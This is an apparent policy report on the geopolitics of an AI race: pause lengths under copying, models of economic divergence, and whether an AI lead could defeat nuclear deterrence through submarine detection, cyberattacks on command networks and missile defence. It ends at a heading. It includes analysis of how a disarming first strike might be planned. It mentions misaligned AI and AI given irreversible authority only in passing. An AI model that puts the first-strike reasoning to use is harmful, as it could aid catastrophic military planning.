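Kokotajlo is right that China's dependence on copying would allow a longer pause, but only extreme dependence would make it much longer. The United States could halt completely for a year before China caught up only if China's own pace were about 30 percent of the American pace or less. For a two-year halt, China's pace would have to be below 4 percent of the American pace.

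Nobody has measured China's own pace. A figure of 4 percent is hard to believe, because DeepSeek has invented methods that other companies use. Ho also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could simply copy. A pace of 30 percent is easier to defend, given how few chips Chinese companies have.

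A leader could slow down instead of stopping completely. If China's own pace were 30 percent and American companies worked at half speed for two years, they would give up a year of progress and still be about two and a half months ahead at the end. A one-year halt gives up the same progress but leaves the two sides level when it ends. The halted leader could then rebuild a lead, but only after a period in which its rival was just as capable. Copying alone never takes followers past a leader whose research stays faster than their own.

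This protection weakens as AI improves. A follower that has copied an automated coder can use it to speed up its own research, so its pace depends less on what the leader does next. Followers also keep copying for a time after the leader stops, because they are still training models on what they collected earlier. A leader that slows down before the automated coder arrives should therefore slow its followers more than one that slows down afterwards.

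### Whether to widen the lead first

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Anthropic has argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, enough to cover a slowdown of an extra year or two, if it and its allies closed the loopholes in chip exports and stopped distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. They would also take time to work. If China's pace is half the American pace, halving the leak rate would eventually double the lead from seven months to 14, but the lead would be only about nine months after one year and about ten and a half by mid-2028, when Kokotajlo expects the automated coder.

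Plan A, the deal that Kokotajlo recommends, would instead raise the leak rate. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train AI, partly so that rivals could catch up. The two approaches suit different conditions, because a leader can safely share its methods only if its rivals have also agreed to slow down.

It is also unclear how far ahead the United States must be before it can slow down. Qian asked people in Washington, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the demand for a larger lead comes more from anxiety than from measured capability, as people point to China's electricity supply, data or engineers whenever the benchmarks show an American lead. Abundant electricity doesn't replace advanced chips that China can't get. Without an agreed number, any lead can seem too small to allow a slowdown, and American companies might still be trying to widen it when the automated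 coder arrives.

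## How a lead could compound into economic dominance

A country that leads in AI could become richer than its rivals and use the extra income to widen its lead. In about half of the simulated races in Sytsma's RAND model, the leader's income per person reaches a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. But the model's inputs make self-improving AI likely, and without it the figure is only about 5 percent. Tom Davidson argues that one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, though probably only if it made a large effort to stop other countries from copying its technology.

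### Four gaps and the forces on them

Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, at a time when AI can do any job that a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its early lead sets off feedback that keeps widening the gap. Four gaps determine how far incomes differ:

| Gap | Forces that widen it | Forces that close it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: how productive each worker is, human or AI | Experience from using AI widely; AI that improves AI | Copying and imitation |
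| Deployment: how much AI is at work in the economy | Better technology | Imitation, saturated markets, hardware shortages |
| Hardware: chips, data centres and energy for AI | Investment out of higher income | Rivals' investment, new suppliers |
| Capital: other machines and buildings | Investment that follows higher productivity | Depreciation |

The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages such as better research institutions push it ahead. These advantages then fade, and the feedback between the gaps determines what happens next. Gaps in the model are logarithmic, so a gap of 0.2 means the leader is 22 percent ahead.

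### When the gap grows without self-improving AI

If hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the race after the head start:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

β is how much the leader's technology improves through the experience of using AI more widely than the follower. ρ is how much better technology helps the leader use AI more widely. λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If λx is −0.2, copying closes the gap at a rate of 20 percent a year, which is a leak rate of 0.2. If λx is positive, the leader's better AI speeds up its own research by more than followers can copy. λz is the equivalent for deployment, and Sytsma assumes that it is always negative.

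When λx is negative too, both gaps keep growing if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop in which deployment improves technology and technology increases deployment. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. Either kind of feedback may be too weak to sustain a gap alone, but together they can widen the gaps faster than copying closes them.

Sytsma's illustration of a strong loop sets β and ρ to 0.9 and both λs to −0.2, so βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is only 0.04. If the technology gap and the deployment gap both start at 0.2, copying takes 0.04 a year off the technology gap and experience from deployment adds 0.18. The technology gap therefore grows by 0.14, or 70 percent of its size, and the deployment gap grows just as fast. If investment adjusts quickly, the income gap is the sum of the two, which makes the leader about 1.5 times as rich as the follower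 at the start, 5 times as rich after two years and 100 times as rich after three and a half.

The leader would probably run short of hardware long before that. It could then gain experience only from the AI its chips can run, so its lead could compound only through income, which pays for more chips. The gap then grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ), where μ is how strongly higher income speeds up hardware growth and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself. In the same illustration, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. If the hardware gap also starts at 0.2, the income gap still grows, but it takes about seven years to become fivefold and 14 years to become a hundredfold.

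A hardware shortage can slow a leader without helping the follower catch up. Slow investment in other capital has a similar effect. When hardware is plentiful, such slow investment delays the income gap but can't stop technology and deployment from reinforcing each other.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulated races with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The two economies converged in roughly a fifth of them. The table shows this share and the share in which one economy's income reached 100 times the other's within 20 years.

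| Head start | Converging, fast investment | Converging, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changes how many races converge, because the strength of the feedback, not the size of the early lead, determines whether the gap widens or narrows. These head starts are not comparable with the current American lead of about seven months. At the top of Sytsma's range, a two-year head start would make the leader about seven times as advanced as the follower in technology, deployment and hardware before the feedback took over.

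A hundredfold gap in income per person would be extreme by historical standards. Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*. For a hundredfold gap to open between two equally rich countries in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If their populations were equal, a leader that then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

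The remaining races, more than a quarter of the total, also diverged, but by much less. After 20 years, their leaders were on average only about 30 percent richer. So although four in five races counted as diverging, fewer ended in dominance.

Technology reinforced itself in 96 percent of the races that reached a hundredfold gap. These races took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and Sytsma reports that some took only three. In the other 4 percent, nearly all of which depended on reinvestment in hardware, the median time was about 14.5 years. These times are counted from when AI can do any human job, so they don't include the years needed to develop such AI.

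### How far the results depend on one range

So many races diverge mainly because of the range for λx. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so λx is positive, meaning technology is self-reinforcing, in five eighths of all draws. All of those races must diverge because λz is negative, which makes λxλz negative, while βρ can't be negative.

No historical technology provides a value for the top of this range, so Sytsma estimated one from the rate at which AI software now improves. Sytsma assumed that automated research would quadruple that rate, that half of the improvement would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's gain would survive copying. Together these give 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5. Some evidence supports the one-half figure, but the one-quarter figure is a simplifying assumption. If only an eighth of the gain survived, the top of the range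 would be about 0.26.

The published counts allow a rough test of what happens without self-reinforcing technology. About 1,500 of the 4,000 races should have had a negative λx. Only 82 of these (about 5 percent) reached a hundredfold gap, and more than half converged. In the model, economic dominance without self-improving AI is possible but uncommon.

The bottom of the range may also underestimate how quickly followers copy the leader. Sytsma based it on how quickly research becomes obsolete, using patent evidence, and the fastest leak rate it allows is 0.3. If China's own AI research runs at half the American pace, the current seven-month gap implies a leak rate of almost 0.9. At that rate, the worked case with scarce hardware would barely diverge. However, Sytsma's technology gap covers the whole economy, and followers may find it harder to copy factories and industrial processes than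 AI models.

Sytsma had no evidence for β or ρ either, and drew values for both from between zero and one. The model also keeps every rate constant for all 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers copied more intensively as they fell further behind, some of the runaway gaps would settle at a very large but finite size. The model has only two sides, so it can't show third countries trading with both or forming an alliance against the leader. The model's results are better evidence about which kinds of feedback matter than about how likely dominance is.

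### What the follower can do at a fivefold gap

Sytsma next took the races that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. The follower could try one of two policies. Full-stack denial combines controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the supplies the leader needs to build more computing capacity. Ecosystem containment tries to keep other countries from using the leader's AI, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

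| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, other races |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in the self-reinforcing races and 6.9 years in the others. Denial works better in the other races because they depend on the links between income, hardware and deployment, which it disrupts, whereas the main feedback in the self-reinforcing races is inside AI research. The results for the other races come from only about 80 races.

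Denial rarely succeeds against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma limited how strong it could be. The strong version lowers λx by 0.06. Self-reinforcing values run from 0 to 0.50, so this makes λx negative in only about an eighth of that range. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research would succeed more often, but a real government might not have such a policy available.

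### Why early action works better

Sytsma concludes that the timing of a follower's response may matter more than its strength. In the self-reinforcing races, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25 percent of the time if the follower began early, but only 11.5 percent of the time if it waited until the gap was fivefold. In the worked case with plentiful hardware, the leader needs two years to go from 1.5 times the follower's income to five times, but only another 18 months to reach a hundred times. A government that waits for an unmistakable fivefold gap has therefore used up more than half of those three and a half years and faces a leader that is pulling away faster.

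The finding holds less well for the other races. In those races, strengthening denial at the fivefold mark was enough to raise its success rate from 30 to 93 percent, and strong denial worked almost equally well at any early starting point. Even in the self-reinforcing races, acting early often delays the threat without ending it. A smaller gap does not weaken the feedback in the model, so a race that avoids a hundredfold gap by year 20 may still reach one later.

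The policies are all acts of denial. Neither side can offer a treaty, the leader can't retaliate, and AI never endangers its owner, so the leader has no reason of its own to slow down. Gan's model includes an agreement but ends when the first country reaches the last AI milestone, so it leaves out the slower economic race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI to a game-theoretic model of the race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

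The denial results still matter for bargaining, because a follower that can slow the leader down can offer not to in return for concessions. If AI research is self-reinforcing, a follower that waits for a fivefold gap has little left to offer, so its chance to bargain may end well before the leader dominates the economy.

### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, reaches a similar worry by a simpler route. Today's economies grow roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But if AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth itself may keep accelerating. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

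Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, a larger economy grows faster and its relative lead widens. Suppose the leader starts 1.5 times as large as its rival and grows at 10 percent a year at first. It is twice as large as the rival after five years, six times as large after nine, and about 50 times as large shortly before year ten. In this model the leader's output becomes infinite at year ten, which is impossible in a real economy, but the example shows how late most of the divergence could come.

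Trade weakens the argument that a single country could turn a lead into economic dominance. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded freely with one another, their larger combined economy would outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies already exceed that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If US output rose by a similar factor relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would reach about 70 percent, and a similar rise would take China to about two thirds.

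No country can make everything it needs, so one that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate foreign parts of the chip supply chain, and its output would fall. Davidson doesn't think this rules out economic dominance, because a country whose output doubled every year or faster would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

Members of a coalition might also hesitate to break away because they foresee being left behind later themselves. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that within a single country the government could prevent a breakaway.

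### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the technology. American AI companies would earn much more by selling to foreign factories than by keeping their systems at home, because most of the world's workers and machines are abroad. Robots might be built in Germany from American designs, for example, and German companies could study them there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Davidson thinks this is most likely if a group of allies restricts AI exports to authoritarian rivals, or if a small group seizes power.

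The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and describes exporting American technology as a way to establish global dominance. Exports would bring in revenue and make other countries more dependent on American suppliers, but if Davidson is right, they would also help the rest of the world keep up.

In online comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo repeated his argument that AI would speed up progress while copying stayed at human speed, so foreign engineers would finish copying a product only after it was obsolete. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying a finished product should be easier than inventing one.

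Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining followers with AI of different quality. Davidson accepted that in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, AI six months behind might well be too weak for German companies to catch up. But he expected followers to obtain AI about as good as the leader's once software progress slowed, and they could still catch up if the industrial expansion had years to run. Kokotajlo expected the leader to own more than half of the world's useful physical capital by then.

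Established companies might also demand a high price for helping the leader. ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, could wait six months and sell to the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around this by buying from ASML's suppliers. Davidson replied that this would take many months, too long for a leader with a six-month advantage.

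### How fast the physical economy would have to grow

Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to leave the others far behind. In Forethought's example, a country with an economy 50 percent larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years and the country is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead, and its economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

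A lead in AI is much shorter than 14 years. If output doubles every year, two economies that follow the same path seven months apart differ in size by a factor of only 1.5. If output doubles every month, it doubles seven times in those seven months, and the factor is again 128. A short lead in AI therefore produces economic dominance only if the physical economy also grows extraordinarily fast or the leader can lengthen the lead.

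Davidson expected physical capital to double in about a year once AI could do all human work. Using standard data on American industry, Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the output of a fully automated economy would double in about the same time. The first doubling would probably take longer, because today's economy devotes only a small part of its capacity to making machines. By contrast, *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that most economists think AI will add a few percentage points to growth at best.

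A single company would need even faster growth. Davidson imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would own more than the rest of the world in nine months, perhaps before competitors caught up in AI. At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years. Davidson initially thought a company probably wouldn't manage this. He later found it more plausible, because the company could start with the much better AI available at the end of a software explosion, but he still thought it unlikely.

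Even a country that produced 90 percent of world output might not keep that share. Davidson argues that its growth would stop once it reached the limits of technology, and others would then catch up. But the country could make its lead permanent if, while still ahead, it claimed most of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Countries would have the best chance of agreeing on how to share that energy before any one of them could take it alone.

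## Whether a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country that has fallen far behind in AI can still refuse the leader's terms if its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, so bargaining could continue even after one country has superintelligence. To dictate terms, the leader would need a way to disarm its rival and enough confidence in that method to risk its own cities. Govind Pimpale, who thinks AI could make this feasible, estimates that it would take two to five years once the lead is large enough. Specialists in submarine warfare expect missile submarines to stay hidden for decades.

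### Why a weaker state can refuse

A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that when both sides have this capability, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington has little leverage over Moscow on the issues Russia cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic resources and can't make it give way either. So even economic dominance might not let a leading state impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival.

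*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that a nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are high enough to risk a nuclear reply. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A leader in AI could win one proxy war after another while the follower kept its own territory but lost influence everywhere else. In talks about AI, a nuclear arsenal would protect the follower from an order to disarm or change its government. It probably couldn't make the leader stop improving its AI unless the follower was ready to treat that progress as a threat to its survival.

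### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The most direct way to remove an arsenal is to destroy it in a single surprise attack. The attacker has to know where every weapon is and hit them all at almost the same time.

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that detect surface wakes. But a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one would ruin the attack. Defenders can also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

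Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, concluded that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, including quantum and space-based sensors, only AI that processes sound from listening devices improved detection, and the gains were gradual. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that navies can use the same new sensors to protect their submarines. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

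Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that submarines will stay hidden. He suggests that radar satellites could spot their wakes, laser satellites could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones could then follow them. But wakes are visible only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Sanchez's study deserves more weight on what the sensors can do because it is more detailed.

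A forecast in decades may be too long if AI speeds up research. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up undersea sensing research tenfold from 2030, so that a century of progress fits into a decade. At that rate, Stefanick's 20 years of safety would shrink to two. They offer the tenfold speedup as an illustration and acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. Faster research wouldn't help much if the obstacle is the physics of seawater.

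Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which can hide under bridges or in tunnels. AI is better suited to this search, because American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can read. It could also narrow the area where a launcher might be, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to destroy that area. Cheap countermeasures such as nets over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks may be enough to restore the defender's protection. However, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* notes that in peacetime both countries keep their launchers in garrisons, where a surprise attack could hit them without any search.

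### Disabling command networks

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. It would have to disable many systems at the same time, with little warning. The American network alone has more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, perhaps by delaying the defender's response while other forces hunt down its weapons. A short delay could matter because, by Pimpale's estimate, missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders need at least 15 to assess an attack and order a reply. But the attacker would probably need to stay inside the defender's network for a long time beforehand, and the defender could mistake the intrusion for the start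 of a nuclear war.

Even cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the crew to fire if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system intended to retaliate automatically if an attack killed the leadership. Goldstein and Salib expect more states to consider such systems, or to let more officers order a launch, if AI seems about to threaten their arsenals. Both steps would preserve deterrence but make accidental nuclear war more likely.

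### Missile defence

An attacker with good enough missile defence would not have to destroy every enemy weapon before launch. Within about 30 minutes, the system would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and destroy the warheads. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

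Decoys and extra missiles usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence would win. But that would be a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold reduction for military hardware, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

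Even a tenfold cost reduction is hard to support with Pimpale's evidence. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, costs other than research and administration make up 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. Pimpale expects further savings from automated manufacturing engineering, cheaper components and less paperwork in defence contracts, but these would have to cut the remaining costs by two thirds to four fifths to reach a tenfold reduction.

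A state facing a perfect missile defense could still retaliate in other ways. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, and a state could smuggle bombs into enemy territory in advance. Goldstein and Salib imagine a state threatening to detonate a large stockpile on its own soil, which could damage the climate everywhere.

### An attack on 300 weapons

If a country has 300 nuclear weapons, each on its own missile, an attack that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 15. For this reason, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), a summary of the interview, concludes that a 95 percent effective first strike would not remove the deterrent. The table shows how the odds change with a better attack or with missile defence, assuming each weapon's fate is independent of the others'.

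| Share of weapons destroyed | Average number left | Chance of no retaliation, without missile defence | Chance of no retaliation, if defences stop 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million | 22% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |

An imperfect first strike and an imperfect missile defence can together overcome nuclear deterrence even if neither could alone. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Firing three at each missile would give about a 91 percent chance of stopping it. If a strike destroyed 95 percent of an adversary's missiles and left 15, the United States would need 45 interceptors, one more than it has. The existing system is therefore almost large enough on paper, though decoys could invalidate this calculation.

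Real failures would also come in clusters, because one undetected submarine or one wrong assumption about the command network could leave dozens of weapons intact. An attack might then have a 95 percent chance of complete success and a 5 percent chance of massive retaliation, and a leader might find those odds more tempting.

The attacker couldn't be sure which row of the table applied, because nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target. Testing malware on a rival's nuclear network could look like the beginning of an attack, and a simulation's accuracy is limited by what the attacker knows about systems the rival keeps secret. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system enough to attack if it reported that it had located all of China's weapons.

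Strategists also disagree about how much a few surviving weapons matter. Many academics think any substantial retaliation makes a first strike pointless. American policy has long aimed to limit damage as well, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. That difference could sway a president who believed nuclear war was already unavoidable, but it is a weak reason to start one.

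### How deterrence could fail

Winter-Levy accepts that a very fast takeoff could leave a rival no time to adapt. He thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than threatened states can respond. He worries especially about AI that analyses intelligence the leader already collects, because rivals might not notice a breakthrough. But they would probably see thousands of new satellites or ocean sensors and have time to respond. Even if the technology arrived overnight, the leader's armed forces would also need time to test it and change their plans.

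Pimpale's longer essay describes how an attack might work in the mid-2030s. The leading country strikes without warning in peacetime, when most of its rival's nuclear weapons are in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. It has hidden its preparations, for instance by disguising orbiting weapons as space data centres. Very accurate missiles with small warheads keep deaths in the tens of thousands instead of the millions, which makes the attack easier for a government to contemplate. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit stop any surviving missiles that the rival launches. Pimpale also considers an open build-up, which might lead the rival to surrender without a fight but would give it time to build countermeasures.

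The plan requires a larger lead than the roughly seven months the United States has today. A follower seven months behind would soon have cheap AI engineering too and could use it to build more missiles and decoys. Pimpale thinks one country will probably pull further ahead once governments guard AI secrets more closely. AI may also help the side that is trying to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises an argument by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective.

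New weapons might let a leader avoid a nuclear exchange. Goldstein and Salib report that Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They think he could be right, but point out that nuclear weapons are simple, isolated from computer networks and hard to find. A leader could also try economic pressure, cyberattacks or propaganda. Winter-Levy thinks such methods have a poor record against nuclear states, though superintelligent AI ran none of those campaigns.

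### Drexler's doubt about winning

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, by the technology researcher Eric Drexler, argues that no state can be confident of winning. New algorithms keep proving forecasts wrong, and AI that automates research will make surprises more frequent. States also don't know what their rivals know. In the Volt Typhoon operation, Chinese hackers were inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone found them in 2023. Even a clear technical lead may not bring victory, because weapons often perform unexpectedly in war and an AI-led conflict could involve new kinds of weapons.

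Drexler concludes that this uncertainty gives rivals a reason to cooperate, for example by checking each other's weapons without revealing how they work. But he accepts that the gap could eventually grow so wide that the winner becomes obvious. A state that believed it was about to lose might then take extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. His argument also depends on leaders recognising how little they know, because an overconfident leader might gamble anyway.

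### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, but it did not use those four years to establish lasting dominance. Winter-Levy explains that American leaders thought the public would not accept a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Later American advantages did not bring lasting dominance either. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale adds that a secret 1983 study found that, under generous assumptions, new American missiles might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

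The American nuclear monopoly is better evidence of what American leaders were willing to do than of what a technological lead makes possible. Another government might have attacked. Today's followers are better protected in one respect, since Russia and China already have many nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none in 1945.

In other respects the comparison is too reassuring. If AI made weapons research ten times as fast, a four-year lead would contain 40 years of ordinary progress, and the leader could keep improving its advantage throughout. It would also be harder to tell when an AI lead had ended or grown into superiority. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the Soviet test on paper filters, yet some officials in Washington still doubted the result. There is no comparable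 way to detect superintelligence. However, the essay also notes that the atomic bomb had an immediate effect, while slow adoption could delay AI's.

### How much time deterrence adds

The delay between technical superiority and the end of bargaining depends on what the leader still has to build:

| What the leader needs | Likely delay |
|---|---|
| Only better analysis and cyberattacks, using existing weapons and sensors | Possibly months, but nobody has a good estimate |
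| New satellites, interceptors and underwater drones | 2 to 5 years, in Pimpale's estimate |
| A way to find submarines that physics may not allow | Decades, or no end at all |

In the quickest case, most of the delay would come from persuading political leaders to trust an untested plan, and Winter-Levy says how long that would take is unknowable. Pimpale reached his figure by judgement rather than calculation, since much of the relevant information is secret. The figure also counts from when one side has a sufficient AI lead, which could happen before superintelligence. If that lead came two years before superintelligence, deterrence would add at most three years after it, and perhaps none.

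The follower's bargaining position could weaken well before its arsenal became useless. Pimpale warns that a leader has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the weaker side, and that arms control has worked only when both sides bore similar burdens. A follower that expects its deterrent to fail in five years would therefore do better to negotiate while the leader still fears retaliation.

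## How the chance to agree can end before anyone is dominant

Rivals can lose the chance to agree while they are still nearly equal in power. A state that expects to fall far behind may prefer to attack or sabotage its rival now, because nothing will hold the rival to its promises once it is much stronger. Faster shifts in power make this more likely. In the worked example below, bargaining breaks down if the balance of power shifts in less than about three and a half years, and Eli Lifland's median estimate for the whole of takeoff is about two years. The chance to agree could also end if a small group seized power in the leading country, or if governments gave AI systems authority that nobody could take back.

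### Why a rising state's promises are worth little

War destroys things that both sides want, so they should normally be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such deals exist under very broad conditions and asked why leaders fail to reach them. One reason is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and may gain by misrepresenting them. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer the deal to fighting but can't trust each other to keep it.

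The commitment problem is especially severe when power is shifting. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its later strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

A state that breaks an ordinary treaty risks losing trade and allies. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that superintelligence could remove this restraint, since other countries couldn't punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. According to the essay, a state that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. That estimate is probably too high if nuclear arsenals remain hard to destroy, but a government may not want to risk its independence by assuming they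 will.

### How fast a shift breaks the bargain

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out how large and rapid a shift in power has to be to prevent a peaceful agreement. Suppose two states divide an annual income worth 1. A war would permanently destroy 0.2 of it, and the winner would take the remaining 0.8 every year. If each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth an average of 0.4 a year to each, so both would rather split the income equally.

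Now suppose one state's chance of winning will jump to 0.9 next year. Fighting will then be worth 0.72 a year to that state, so it will accept nothing less, and the declining state can keep at most 0.28. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's income, that doesn't make up for getting at most 0.28 in every later year, so the declining state does better by fighting now for 0.4 a year.

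If the chance instead rises by 0.05 a year for eight years, the rising state can insist on only 0.44 next year. That leaves up to 0.56 for the declining state, which has no reason to attack just to avoid next year's change.

Powell's general condition compares how much the rising state's prospects from fighting improve between one period and the next with how much the two sides together save by not fighting. If the improvement is larger, the bargain fails. For states that value the future almost as much as the present, the condition becomes

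Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the income that fighting destroys. The jump gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2, so the bargain fails. A single step of 0.05 gives only 0.04.

Passing this test at every step doesn't guarantee peace, because small steps add up. Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. In the example, the rising state can credibly offer at most the whole income until the shift is complete. The table converts what the declining state would receive in that case into an equal yearly amount, to compare with the 0.40 it expects from fighting at the start.

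| How the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | States discount future income by 5 percent a year | By 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| One jump after a year | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Eight yearly steps | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The gradual shift allows a deal between states that discount the future by 5 percent a year, but not between more patient ones. If AI compressed the eight steps into eight months, the 0.52 would fall to 0.30, because the rising state could offer only eight months of income. At a 5 percent discount rate, the shift must last at least about three and a half years for a deal to hold. A real government wouldn't give up its whole income for years, so in practice the shift would have to be even slower.

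Superintelligence may also look like a prize that only one side can have. Powell showed that this doesn't rule out a deal. In the example, drawing lots would give each side an expected 0.5, compared with 0.4 from fighting, but the loser might not accept the result. Concessions that change future power cause a similar problem. If the United States let China buy advanced chips in return for a pause, the chips would strengthen China in the next negotiation.

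The destruction a war would cause discourages states from starting one. By Powell's condition, even the sudden jump doesn't justify a war that destroys more than about 29 percent of the stakes, and a nuclear war would destroy far more. A state that fears being overtaken therefore has more reason to choose an attack small enough to contain.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

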